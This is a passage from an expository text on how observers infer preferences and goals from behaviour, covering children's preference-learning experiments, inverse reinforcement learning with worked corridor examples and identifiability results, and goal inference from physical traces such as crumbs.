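$$U_i = \sum_k x_{ik}\,w_k, \qquad w_k \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

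The first assumption is that the utility of option $i$ is the sum of the values of its features, $U_i = \sum_k w_k x_{ik}$, where $x_{ik}$ is 1 if the option has feature $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is how much the principal values that feature. Because utility depends only on features, the observer can predict choices among options the principal has never seen. If someone keeps picking different objects that are all red, the observer can predict that they will like a new red object.

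The second assumption is that each $w_k$ has a normal prior centred on zero, so liking and disliking are equally likely and strong feelings are rarer than weak ones. A larger $\sigma^2$ means the observer expects stronger tastes and therefore more consistent choices, so the model doesn't need a separate β.

The observer updates this prior on Squirrel's five picks and then gives Squirrel a toy. Lucas and colleagues assume the child picks each toy as often as Squirrel would. This helps to explain why children fell short of 2 out of 2 even when discs were rare. If Squirrel valued discs 2 units more than either other toy, it would itself take the disc from the final three only 79 per cent of the time.

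*A rational model of preference learning and choice prediction by children* (2008), an earlier paper by the group, reports a correlation of 0.93 between the model's predictions and the children's choices. The model has essentially one adjustable number, $\sigma^2$, and the fit hardly changed for any value above 1. That is reassuring, but the data consist of a few averages from three groups of children, and many models that use the proportions in the right direction would fit them well.

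Kushnir and colleagues favoured a simpler account, in which children just notice that a run of picks doesn't look random and conclude that the principal likes the toy. They would then know that Squirrel had a preference but not how strong it was. Lucas and colleagues report an experiment by Hu and others that distinguishes between the two accounts. Four-year-olds saw a puppet choose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. The puppet had taken B more often than A, but 86 per cent of the children judged that it preferred A. When each toy was compared with one the children hadn't seen before, 82 per cent judged that the puppet preferred A to the new toy, 57 per cent B and 36 per cent C.

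This is good evidence that children track how consistently the principal chooses, but weaker evidence that they distinguish a mild preference from none, because a puppet that mildly prefers B is at most 2.3 times as likely as an indifferent one to choose it seven times out of ten. Children who were unsure whether the puppet liked B would have answered in much the same way.

### What else could Squirrel have done?

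The model and the children disagreed in one case. When the box held only discs, the model predicted that children would choose the disc, the flower and the cylinder a third of the time each, but they chose the disc 48 per cent of the time. The difference from guessing was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. But Lucas and colleagues point out a sensible reason for it, which is that Squirrel could have left the discs in the box and done something else.

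In the 2008 paper, adding one unseen alternative to each of Squirrel's choices raised the correlation from 0.93 to 0.95. How much the children should have inferred depends on how they pictured that alternative. If doing nothing is one option alongside 38 discs, a Squirrel that values a disc at 2 more than doing nothing is only 1.1 times as likely to take five discs as one that is indifferent. If Squirrel first decides whether to take a toy and then which one, the ratio is 17, the same as for the half-and-half box.

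Lucas and colleagues suggest that if the experimenter makes it clear that Squirrel has to take something, the children's leaning towards the disc should disappear. The school faced the same question when it considered whether custom had obliged its patron to send the crates.

To infer a preference from a choice, an observer has to know the *option set*, meaning everything the principal could have done and knew they could do. Outside the laboratory, nobody shows the observer these options. An observer who imagines many attractive alternatives that weren't there will greatly overestimate how much the principal wanted what they chose.

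A principal's expression is also evidence, and it can conflict with what the choice suggests. In *Five-Year-Old Children Integrate Jointly Across Probabilistic and Social Domains*, Balakrishnan (2012) had a puppet armadillo pull five toys of one kind from a jar where that kind was either rare or common, and exclaim "yay!" or "yuck!" each time. She concluded that the 64 children, aged three to five, took account of both the mix in the jar and the exclamation, but the overall effect of the exclamation was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

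### Broccoli and crackers

The children who watched Squirrel had no particular reason to prefer discs to flowers themselves. Observers who do have a strong preference have to decide whether it is evidence about other people's preferences.

Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, gave toddlers a bowl of raw broccoli and a bowl of Goldfish crackers. Over 90 per cent preferred the crackers. An experimenter then tasted both foods. With half the toddlers, she showed delight at the crackers and disgust at the broccoli, and with the rest she did the reverse. She then put her hand midway between the bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?"

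When the experimenter liked crackers, 72 per cent of the 14-month-olds who gave her anything gave her crackers, as did 76 per cent of the 18-month-olds. When she liked broccoli, 69 per cent of the 18-month-olds who gave her anything gave her broccoli, compared with 12.5 per cent of the 14-month-olds. Most of the younger children offered her crackers even though they had just watched her grimace at one.

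The famous 12.5 per cent comes from one child out of eight. Most of the 14-month-olds (68 per cent) gave the experimenter nothing, rising to 81 per cent when she liked broccoli. Repacholi and Gopnik think many were shy of giving food to a stranger. They also suspect that some of those who held back were puzzled by a person who liked broccoli, and were beginning to see that tastes differ. The older group's result is more reliable because it rests on 26 offers, but the younger half of that group gave broccoli 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, while the older half gave it 92 per cent of the time.

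Repacholi and Gopnik doubt that the older toddlers were just trying to make her smile again, because the disgusted face amused the children more than the happy one. If they had wanted a reaction, they should have offered the crackers.

### When it is reasonable to assume that others want what you want

Lucas and colleagues argue that the younger toddlers could have been reasoning soundly from too little data, rather than failing to understand.

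They compare two hypotheses. On the first, everybody has the same tastes. On the second, each person has their own. *Bayesian model comparison* scores a hypothesis $M$ by how probable it made the data $D$, averaged over every value that its unknown tastes $w$ could have had:

$$P(D \mid M) = \int P(D \mid w, M)\,p(w \mid M)\,dw$$

A more flexible hypothesis can fit more patterns, but it has to spread its probability over all of them. The hypothesis that each person has their own tastes gives some probability to a family in which the child loves crackers and the mother can't stand them. If the family's tastes turn out to be similar, the simpler hypothesis that tastes are shared scores better, because it put more of its probability on that outcome.

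In a hypothetical example, a toddler picks crackers over broccoli at 80 per cent of snacks, and the toddler's mother does so at 60 per cent. The first hypothesis is that everyone has the same tastes, so a single rate governs both of them, and the second is that each has a separate rate. The toddler starts out 90 per cent confident in the first hypothesis, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After watching some number of family snacks, the toddler sees a stranger take broccoli once.

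| Snacks seen for each of the two | Odds from the family's choices | Probability that everyone has the same tastes, after the stranger's choice | Chance that the stranger takes broccoli again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 to 1 for the same tastes | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 2.4 to 1 for personal tastes | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 19 to 1 for personal tastes | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 200 | about 1,700 to 1 for personal tastes | 0.003 | 0.67 |

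After ten snacks each, the toddler has seen eight crackers against six, which a single rate of 0.7 could easily produce. After 200 each, the gap is 160 against 120, which a single rate can't explain. In every row, the stranger chooses broccoli once. In the top row, the toddler treats that choice as a small addition to the family's record and expects the stranger to choose crackers next time. By the bottom row, the toddler no longer uses the family's record to predict the stranger's next choice and relies only on the choice of broccoli.

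Lucas and colleagues ran a fuller simulation of this kind, with a child, a parent and a sibling, in which the child saw ten of its own choices for every one of theirs. As the data grew, the predictions moved from crackers towards broccoli. With even prior odds, they first swung briefly the other way, which Repacholi and Gopnik's data don't show. Giving the simpler hypothesis a prior of 0.9 brought the simulation closer to the toddlers' behavior. But Lucas and colleagues chose that prior after seeing the results, and two age groups, one of them with eight offers, provide only a weak test of the curve's shape.

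One testable prediction of this account is that children who see more disagreement should grasp sooner that tastes differ. Repacholi and Gopnik had already tested a similar idea and found that toddlers with siblings did no better than those without. However, few of the toddlers had siblings, and a sibling who also prefers crackers would show them little disagreement.

Another prediction is better supported: a child who is undecided between the two hypotheses should respond to how strong the evidence of an unusual taste is, which depends on the available options. Lucas and colleagues describe an experiment by Ma and Xu in which 16-month-olds saw an adult choose a boring toy six times. When there had been plenty of exciting toys to choose instead, 44 per cent of the children later offered the adult a boring toy, compared with 9 per cent when the boring toy had been the only option. Kayhan and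 colleagues note that two-year-olds in the same research also began by assuming that the adult shared their taste, and gave up the assumption only when the adult's picks were clearly not random.

An observer who has seen a stranger act only once or twice, but has years of experience of their own tastes, will rely mostly on their own tastes to judge what the stranger likes, and often should. The danger is that the observer's own choices are so numerous that they outweigh everyone else's. In the simulation, this happens for as long as the child believes that everyone has the same tastes.

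### Personal taste or everybody's taste

Most real preferences fall between the two hypotheses, because people share some tastes with their family or country but not with everyone. In *When Choices Are Not Personal*, Diesendruck, Salzer and colleagues (2015) showed preschoolers one or two demonstrators picking a type of toy that made up 18, 50 or 100 per cent of those available. The children took one demonstrator's choices as a sign of that individual's taste only. When two demonstrators made the same choice, the children expected others of the same kind to share the preference. They expected a different kind of agent to share it only when both demonstrators had picked a type of toy that made up 18 per cent of those available.

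A good statistician would do roughly the same, because every disc Squirrel takes is evidence about Squirrel alone. To learn whether squirrels in general like discs, we would need to observe a second squirrel, preferably one that isn't copying the first.

Toddlers will generalise one person's preference to others with the same group label. Pronovost and Scott (2021), in *20-month-olds Use Social Categories to Make Inductive Inferences about Agents' Preferences*, introduced 72 infants to two invented groups, Topids in pink turtlenecks and Brinkos in plaid shirts. One Topid chose between two odd-coloured foods three times, taking the same one each time. Another woman then came in alone and chose. If she was also a Topid, the infants looked for 17.5 seconds when she took the other food and 9.3 seconds when she took the same one. If she was a Brinko, they looked for about 12 seconds whichever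 food she took.

The second woman had not seen the first eat, and no other Topid was in the room, so the infants probably did not expect her to copy a companion or give in to social pressure. This suggests they thought the food was something Topids like. A control group could tell the two Topids apart, so the infants had not mistaken one for the other. Infants may make this inference only about food. Pronovost and Scott cite an earlier experiment in which 14-month-olds who had seen two people greet each other warmly expected them to like the same food but had no such expectation about objects.

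Toddlers can also use someone else's tastes to predict their own. In an experiment by Fawcett and Markson, which Lucas and colleagues model in both papers, two-year-olds met one adult who liked the toys they liked and one who liked duller toys. Each adult then praised a toy hidden in a container. The children chose the hidden toy that the like-minded adult had praised, and did the same with hidden books. When the hidden items were very different from those used to show the adults' tastes, such as food after television programmes, the children showed no consistent pattern. They had evidently learned that they shared the adult's tastes in toys and similar things, without assuming that they agreed about everything.

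Adults also infer the preferences of people they have never watched. In *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2025) asked people in a virtual environment to decide whom to copy. One model assumed that people sort others into groups with similar preferences, then guess a newcomer's tastes from markers of group membership. It predicted participants' decisions better than a range of simpler rules did. Participants used a group marker when it had gone along with relevant preferences in the past, rather than just copying members of their own group. A marker that was informative for one kind of choice could be useless for another.

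## What demonstrations can and cannot reveal about a reward

When Squirrel took a disc, it wanted the disc itself. But many actions are worth taking only for what they lead to later, so an observer who sees a few steps of a plan has to infer their purpose. A *demonstration* is a recording of the states an agent passed through and the actions it took in them. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrations, the reverse of reinforcement learning, in which a program uses a reward to learn how to act.

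*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether an optimal controller's behaviour reveals the cost function it minimises. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 2000 with the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning.

An observer can repeat a behaviour by copying it, but the reward matters when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and has rarely changed the rate. There is little record of what Danes do under a low tax, so economists estimated what car owners value and calculated how they would respond to a lower tax. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

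### A test for optimal behaviour

An agent in a corridor with three cells, L, M and R, has two buttons, "left" and "right", which each move it one cell in that direction. The end walls block it, so pressing "right" in R leaves it in R. The agent starts in L and presses "right" in every cell, so it walks to R and stays there.

Suppose that at each step the agent receives a reward that depends only on its cell, and that a reward one step later counts for γ = 0.9 as much (γ is the *discount factor*). The value of a cell is the total discounted reward the agent collects from there on. If the agent always presses "right", the values satisfy

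$$V = r + \gamma P_{\text{right}} V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = (I - \gamma P_{\text{right}})^{-1} r$$

where $r$ lists the rewards of the three cells, $P_{\text{right}}$ records where "right" leads from each cell, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

Always pressing "right" is optimal if the agent could never gain by pressing "left" once and then going back to "right". This is Ng and Russell's condition:

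$$(P_{\text{right}} - P_{\text{left}})(I - \gamma P_{\text{right}})^{-1} r \ge 0$$

It gives one inequality for each cell, and an agent with more buttons would need a set of inequalities for each alternative. In the corridor, the three inequalities reduce to two:

$$r_R \ge r_M \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1\,r_M + 0.9\,r_R \ge r_L$$

A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition, because it makes the left side zero whatever the agent does. Under this reward, walking right is as good as any other action. Many other rewards also satisfy the condition.

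| Reward in L | Reward in M | Reward in R | What the agent would be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | It wants to be in R |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | It wants to get out of L |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | It likes each cell better than the one before |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | It likes L better than M, but R is worth the crossing |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | It wants to be in R, with the numbers 100 times larger |
| 7 | 7 | 8 | It wants to be in R, with 7 added everywhere |
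| 0 | 0 | 0 | It doesn't care |

An agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A, as the first two rows show. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) uses this ambiguity to introduce the problem.

Watching a perfectly rational agent in the corridor can't reveal the scale of its rewards, however long we watch, because multiplying them all by 100 leaves the best policy unchanged. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged, as long as the agent can't end the walk early.

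To choose among the rewards, Ng and Russell picked the one with the largest gap between the best action and the second best, according to *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011). If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and we add up the gaps over the three cells, this rule gives the corridor rewards of −1, −1 and 1. The rule assumes that the agent cares as strongly as the limits allow, but nothing in the walk supports that. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis add that the method needs a good estimate of what the agent does in every state, and that in some worlds the best two actions always tie, so there is no gap to maximise.

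### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a less obvious ambiguity in 1999. *Potential-based shaping* gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a long path, nearly all of these additions cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

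When the shaping terms are summed, only the starting state's potential is left. The agent can't change where it started, so shaping changes every policy's total reward by the same amount and doesn't affect which policy is best.

For example, if we start with the reward of 1 in R and give M a potential of 10, stepping into M earns a bonus of 9. Leaving M costs 10 one step later, which is worth 9 at the moment of stepping in. An observer who inferred this reward would say that the agent loves entering M and hates leaving it, but the agent would still walk straight to R.

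### Bayesian IRL

*Bayesian IRL*, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced, keeps all the candidate rewards and gives each a probability. It works in four steps:

1. Choose a prior over rewards.
2. For each reward, calculate $Q^*(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards.
3. Assume that the agent picks actions by the Boltzmann rule, so that $P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, and multiply these probabilities along the demonstration.
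4. Multiply by the prior and rescale, as in any use of Bayes' rule.

For simplicity, suppose the agent takes two steps, without discounting and with β = 1. The first hypothesis is that every step ending in R has a reward of 2, the second is that every step ending in L has a reward of −2, and the third is that the agent is indifferent. Under either of the first two, pressing "right" is 2 better than pressing "left" at both steps, so the agent presses it with probability 0.88 each time and completes the walk with probability 0.78. An indifferent agent completes it with probability 0.25. If the three hypotheses start out equally likely, observing one completed walk raises the probability of each of the first two to 0.43 and lowers that of indifference to 0.14.

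Three perfect walks reduce the probability of indifference to less than 2 per cent, but no number of them can distinguish liking R from disliking L. A mistake would help, because an agent that stays in L on the first step can no longer reach R. An agent that likes R then has nothing left to gain and presses either button with equal probability, while one that dislikes L presses "right" 88 per cent of the time.

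Real problems have too many possible rewards to list, so programs sample them. In Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's version, the program draws a reward and a value of β from the prior, calculates how an agent with that reward and β would act, and finds the probability of the demonstration. It keeps the new draw if the demonstration is more probable under it than under the last one kept. Otherwise, it keeps the new draw with a probability equal to the ratio of the new probability to the old one. After many rounds, the program has kept each reward roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

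Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found that a program could use these samples to act better than the demonstrator, judged by the demonstrator's own preferences. It could do so because the model treats some observed actions as mistakes, which a program that simply copied the demonstrator would repeat.

### Maximum-entropy IRL and soft values

In Bayesian IRL, the agent may slip at this step but values its options as if it would never slip again. *Maximum-entropy IRL*, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed from 2008, removes this inconsistency. The agent maximises its reward plus 1/β times the *entropy* of its choices, a measure of how evenly it spreads them. This leads to the *soft value equations*:

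$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{a} e^{\beta Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))}$$

The first equation is the standard one, in which an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The second replaces the value of the best action with a smoothed maximum, which is always a little higher. The third is the Boltzmann rule, which gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. When the number of steps is fixed, the observer works backwards from the last step.

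The table applies both methods to the agent for which a step ending in R is worth 2.

| Two-step corridor, β = 1 | Bayesian IRL | Maximum-entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Value of being in M with one step left | 2 | 2.13 |
| Value of being in L with one step left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Chance of "right" at the first step | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Chance of "right" at the second step, from M | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Chance of the whole walk | 0.78 | 0.71 |

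In L with one step left, neither button earns anything, but the choice between the two gives the state a soft value of log 2 = 0.69. This reduces the loss from staying in L, so the agent stays there more often.

When each action has only one possible outcome and rewards are not discounted, the probability of a whole path is proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{total reward}}$. The agent has four possible two-step paths. One earns 2 and the other three earn nothing, so with $\beta = 1$ the agent takes the path that earns 2 with probability $e^2/(e^2+3) = 0.71$.

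To infer the reward, the observer lists *features* of the world that might matter, such as reaching R, and treats the reward as a weighted sum of them. The program guesses the weights, solves the soft value equations, and predicts how much of each feature the agent would collect. If the demonstrations contain more of a feature than predicted, the program raises that feature's weight, and if they contain less, it lowers the weight. It repeats this until the predicted totals match those in the demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that this is a convex problem, so the program can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

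If the agent reaches R in seven walks out of ten, the weight $x$ has to satisfy $e^x/(e^x+3) = 0.7$, which gives $x = 1.95$. If it reaches R in every walk, whether there are ten or only one, no finite weight fits, because under any finite weight the agent would occasionally fail. When a small sample contains no failures, the estimated weight depends entirely on a prior or on a limit the observer has set on the weights.

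### What a Boltzmann-rational agent gives away

How often a Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes shows how strongly it prefers one action to another. If its reward were zero, it would press both buttons equally often, so a strong tendency to press the right-hand button rules that out. If the observer knows β, the scale of the reward is fixed too, because the more reward a mistake would lose, the less often the agent makes it.

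Suppose the observer has watched for so long that it knows exactly how often the agent presses each button in each cell. Cao and colleagues proved that the rewards which explain this behaviour are exactly those of the form

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. Whatever $v$ the observer picks turns out to be the soft value function for the resulting reward. The last two terms are potential-based shaping again, with $\Phi = -v$.

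Counting the unknowns gives the same result. The corridor has three cells and two buttons, so a reward that can depend on both the cell and the button has six unknown numbers. The agent's behaviour provides only three independent probabilities, one per cell, because the chances of "left" and "right" add up to 1. That leaves three numbers free, one for each cell.

The simplest choice is $v = 0$, which makes the reward for each action the logarithm of how often the agent takes it, divided by β. Under this reward, the agent walks right because it likes pressing "right". Rawat and Rust call it a trivial estimator, which fits the data perfectly but generally isn't the true reward.

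Economists often supply the missing numbers by assuming that they know the reward of one action in each state, for instance that doing nothing is worth zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model will still fit the observed behaviour perfectly, but its rewards will be wrong and its predictions for new circumstances may be wrong too.

### A second corridor

Suppose someone swaps the wires, so that "right" now moves the agent left and "left" moves it right. A rational agent that only wants to be in R will start pressing "left". But if the shaped reward from earlier gives its bonus of 9 for pressing "right" in L, an agent with that reward will never leave L, because it can press "right" against the left-hand wall and collect 9 at every step. A single observation of the agent in the rewired corridor therefore distinguishes two rewards that were indistinguishable in the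 original one.

For a Boltzmann-rational agent, two rewards that explain its behaviour in the first world can differ only by a shaping term for that world. If they also explain its behaviour in the second, their difference must be a shaping term there too. Ambiguity therefore survives only if functions $v$ and $w$ exist such that, for every state and action,

$$v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_1[v(s')] = w(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_2[w(s')]$$

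where $\mathbb{E}_1$ and $\mathbb{E}_2$ are averages over the next state in the two worlds. Constant functions always satisfy this, so the observer can never learn the reward's overall level. Cao and colleagues proved that if the worlds are different enough that nothing else satisfies it, the observer can recover the reward up to that constant. Two different discount factors can do the same job. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the term *value-distinguishing* for pairs of worlds that meet the requirement. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) approaches the condition from the other side, by asking when shaping in each of two worlds can produce the same reward.

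Swapping the wires passes the test and leaves only one of the three free numbers undetermined, the constant. Locking a door between M and R fails the test and leaves two undetermined, because the passage between L and M works the same way whether the door is locked or open. A bonus for crossing that passage one way and an equal penalty for coming back therefore cancel in both worlds.

The result assumes that the agent's reward for pressing a given button in a given cell stays the same when the wires change. If the agent instead received the bonus for entering M, the bonus would depend on the agent's movements and cancel in every corridor. No second world could then reveal the bonus, but the observer wouldn't need to know about it because it would never change what the agent does.

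### Acting on the rewards that remain

An observer who has seen the agent in only one corridor may still have to act for it somewhere new. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare three approaches by their *regret*, how much worse a policy does under the true reward than the best policy would. Some methods pick any reward that fits the demonstrations, which often fails in practice. Others minimise the worst regret that any fitting reward could cause, which can be overcautious and hard to compute. The third group minimises average regret. This is the same as planning for the average of the fitting rewards, because a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards it collects.

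The average depends on the prior. The obvious choice, which treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, makes some behaviours more likely to be optimal than others. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, there are eight fixed ways of assigning a button to each cell. With this prior on each cell's reward, always pressing "right" is optimal with probability 0.32. Pressing "right" in L, "left" in M and "right" in R is optimal with probability zero, because it is optimal only if all three cells have the same reward.

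Lazzati and Metelli design priors that treat every policy equally. For a perfectly rational agent, the average reward is then 1 for each action the agent took in the states it visited, 0 for the alternatives in those states, and the same intermediate value for every action in other states. Planning with this reward in the original environment is guaranteed to produce a policy that is optimal under the agent's true reward.

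In a new world, following this average amounts to repeating the agent's actions. In the rewired corridor, a program that did so would press "right" and end up against the wall in L, whatever the agent had wanted. The researchers' simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, where the new world also reversed the arrows, likewise produced policies aimed at repeating the demonstrated actions.

It is debatable whether an observer should want a prior that is neutral between policies. Most people would think an agent was more likely to be heading for R than to enjoy pressing a particular button, and that belief would let them predict that the agent will switch buttons when the wires change.

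### How many demonstrations are enough?

The results on ambiguity assumed that the observer knew the agent's behaviour exactly. A real observer has some number $N$ of demonstrations, and may never have seen the agent in some of the situations that matter. Suppose the agent visits $S$ states, and each of them turns up in any one demonstration with probability at least $p$. If the demonstrations are independent, the chance that all $N$ of them miss a particular state is at most $(1-p)^N$. Adding this up over all the states gives

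$$P(\text{missing at least one state}) \le S(1-p)^N$$

| Demonstrations | Bound with S = 20 and p = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 7.2 (no guarantee) |
| 59 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.12 |
| 117 | 0.05 |

A probability can't be more than 1, so a bound of 7.2 guarantees nothing. If every state appeared in exactly 5 per cent of demonstrations, 7.2 would also be the average number of states missing from 20 demonstrations. The observer would then not have seen how the agent acts in about a third of the states it visits.

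Lazzati and Metelli prove a closely related result for an agent that always takes the same action in a given state. One visit to a state then reveals the agent's action there, so $\ln(S/\delta)/p$ demonstrations are enough to calculate their average reward exactly with probability $1-\delta$. In this example, 95 per cent confidence requires 120 demonstrations. Each must have at least as many steps as the world has states, so that it could reach them all.

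If the agent chooses partly at random, the observer has to estimate frequencies, which takes far more data. Suppose the agent has two actions in each state and takes each at least a tenth of the time. The corresponding guarantee for maximum-entropy IRL requires about 830,000 demonstrations to keep the error in every log-probability to at most 0.5. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer would usually be enough, though still more than for an agent that never chooses at random. Even then, the observer has learned only how the agent behaves, and the ambiguity about $v$ remains.

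Shehab and colleagues measured how much data a harder version of the problem needs. Their simulated agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid for 50 steps, and its reward changed abruptly at five random moments. Their algorithm looks for the explanation with the fewest changes, and it finds all five when given the agent's exact behaviour. It found an average of 1.1 changes with 200,000 demonstrations and 3.5 with a million, and it needed 8 million to find all five every time. These averages cover only ten reward functions, but they rise clearly with more data. The algorithm needed so many demonstrations because the agent's behaviour could differ at every step, so it had to estimate a separate set of probabilities for each cell at each of the 50 steps. When data were short, it missed some changes but never reported too many.

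### How priors and features reduce the number

The school in the first section learned a good deal from one crate because it was considering only two values for its patron. A strong prior always helps an observer learn more from little evidence, but it also prevents the observer from discovering anything the prior excludes.

Features similarly reduce how much the observer must estimate. A world with 20 states and five actions has 100 rewards to estimate, one for each pair of state and action, but if the reward depends on three features, the observer needs only three weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with enough demonstrations, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many demonstrations. In the corridor, seven successes in ten walks give an estimated weight of 1.95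 with a standard error of about 0.7, and 28 in 40 would reduce the standard error to about 0.35. When each action has only one possible outcome and the model is correct, the squared error is also proportional to the number of features, and no method can do much better.

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the features and β, and that every combination of weights affects the agent's behaviour. It measures errors by how much they affect behaviour, so its guarantee is weaker for weights that matter little in the environment the observer watched. It still holds if the features omit something the agent cares about, but the estimate then approaches the best fit those features allow, which may not be the agent's reward.

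Shehab and colleagues' second method is for cases where the observer doesn't know the features. It assumes only that the reward at every moment is a mix of the same few features, and looks for the smallest set that explains the behaviour. Given the agent's exact behaviour on an open grid, the method produced a reward that also predicted the agent's behaviour well on a grid with barriers and on one with sticky cells. It did better on those two grids than the standard maximum-entropy method, even though the researchers had given that method the true features.

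Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning, in which Google Maps learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. The model has 360 million parameters, more than three for every trip, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Recommending routes on roads that people already use requires only a reward that ranks those routes well, which need not be the one true reward.

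### Choosing where to watch

An observer who can change the agent's surroundings can learn much faster. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), the observer adds known rewards to the agent's unknown ones and watches what the agent does. In every state, the agent can either stay or leave for a reference state worth zero. If the agent stays when the observer adds −0.5 to a state's reward, the state itself is worth at least 0.5 to the agent. The observer then chooses the next addition to halve the remaining range of possible values.

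If all the rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven rounds are enough to find each one to within 0.01. The number of states makes no difference, because each demonstration shows what the person does in all of them. The known payments also reveal the scale of the rewards, which a rational agent's behavior would not otherwise show. But the method requires that the person never make a mistake and that the observer be able to set up any task.

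*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers a more realistic case where the observer can only choose from a fixed set of worlds and the agent is Boltzmann-rational. The algorithm first tries each world in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the world that should reveal most about what is still uncertain. The paper proves that after the first phase, the worst regret across the set falls roughly as 1/N, however many worlds the set contains. The proof assumes that the observer knows the features and β.

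In a test with 100 random mazes, simulated agents tried to reach one of three goals. An observer who actively chose the mazes from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as one who took them in turn did after 100. The version with a proof needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up, so its first phase seems longer than necessary.

The algorithm often picked mazes with no solution. When walls blocked every goal, the agent wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the cells it could reach. An observer who watched only successful journeys could not have learned this directly.

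Another test used ten randomly generated worlds, some nearly alike and others very different. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers checked the learned rewards in 1,000 new worlds. The worst regret was 0.13 when the observer actively chose which world to watch, 0.20 when it took the worlds in turn, and 0.24 when it watched only one. Copying the agent's actions from one world, without learning a reward, gave 0.20, slightly better than learning a reward from one world. More demonstrations from the same worlds can't remove all of this regret, because the best actions in a new world may depend on parts of the reward that none of the old ones revealed.

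An observer cannot change the environment of a principal who is absent or dead, though records may show the same person acting under different conditions. Amin and colleagues also study an observer who cannot choose the tasks. For each task, the observer proposes what to do, and the person demonstrates only if the proposal is worse than the best option by more than a set margin ε. The observer keeps a region of rewards that are still possible and acts on the one at its centre. Each correction rules out about half the region.

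If the reward has $d$ unknown numbers, the observer makes at most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$ mistakes, even if an opponent picks the tasks. But the observer may never find the true reward. If the same task comes up every day, one demonstration teaches the observer what to do, and the observer learns nothing more about what the person wants until the task changes.

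## How people read a goal from a trace left on a floor

A demonstration shows what the agent did, but often the observer has only a *trace*, a physical mark found after the agent has gone. *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022) gives the example of an empty reception desk with a chewed pencil, a half-finished crossword and a mobile phone on it. A passer-by might conclude that the receptionist was restless, had little to do and meant to come back soon.

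Their experiments used a much simpler scene. Each picture showed the plan of a room on a seven-by-seven grid, with one to three doors, a possible goal in each of three corners (A, B and C) and a small pile of cookie crumbs on the floor. A visitor had entered through one of the doors and headed for one of the goals, dropping the crumbs on the way. The task was to work out which door the visitor had used and which goal they had headed for.

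### Adding up the possible paths

The visitor's path would answer both questions, but the observer never saw it. The model therefore considers every path the visitor could have taken. For a door $d$, a goal $g$ and a scene $s$ with crumbs in a particular place,

$$P(d,g \mid s) \propto P(d,g)\sum_{t} P(s \mid t)\,P(t \mid d,g)$$

$P(t \mid d,g)$ is the chance that a visitor who entered by door $d$ and wanted goal $g$ would take path $t$. The model computes it with the Boltzmann rule, using a penalty of 1 for each step and a β of about 6.7. With this β, the visitor hardly ever wastes a step but chooses freely between equally short routes.

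$P(s \mid t)$ is the chance that a visitor on path $t$ would leave the crumbs where they are. In the model, each visitor drops one pile and is equally likely to drop it at any point on the path. The chance is therefore 1 divided by the length of the path if the path crosses the crumbs, and 0 if it doesn't.

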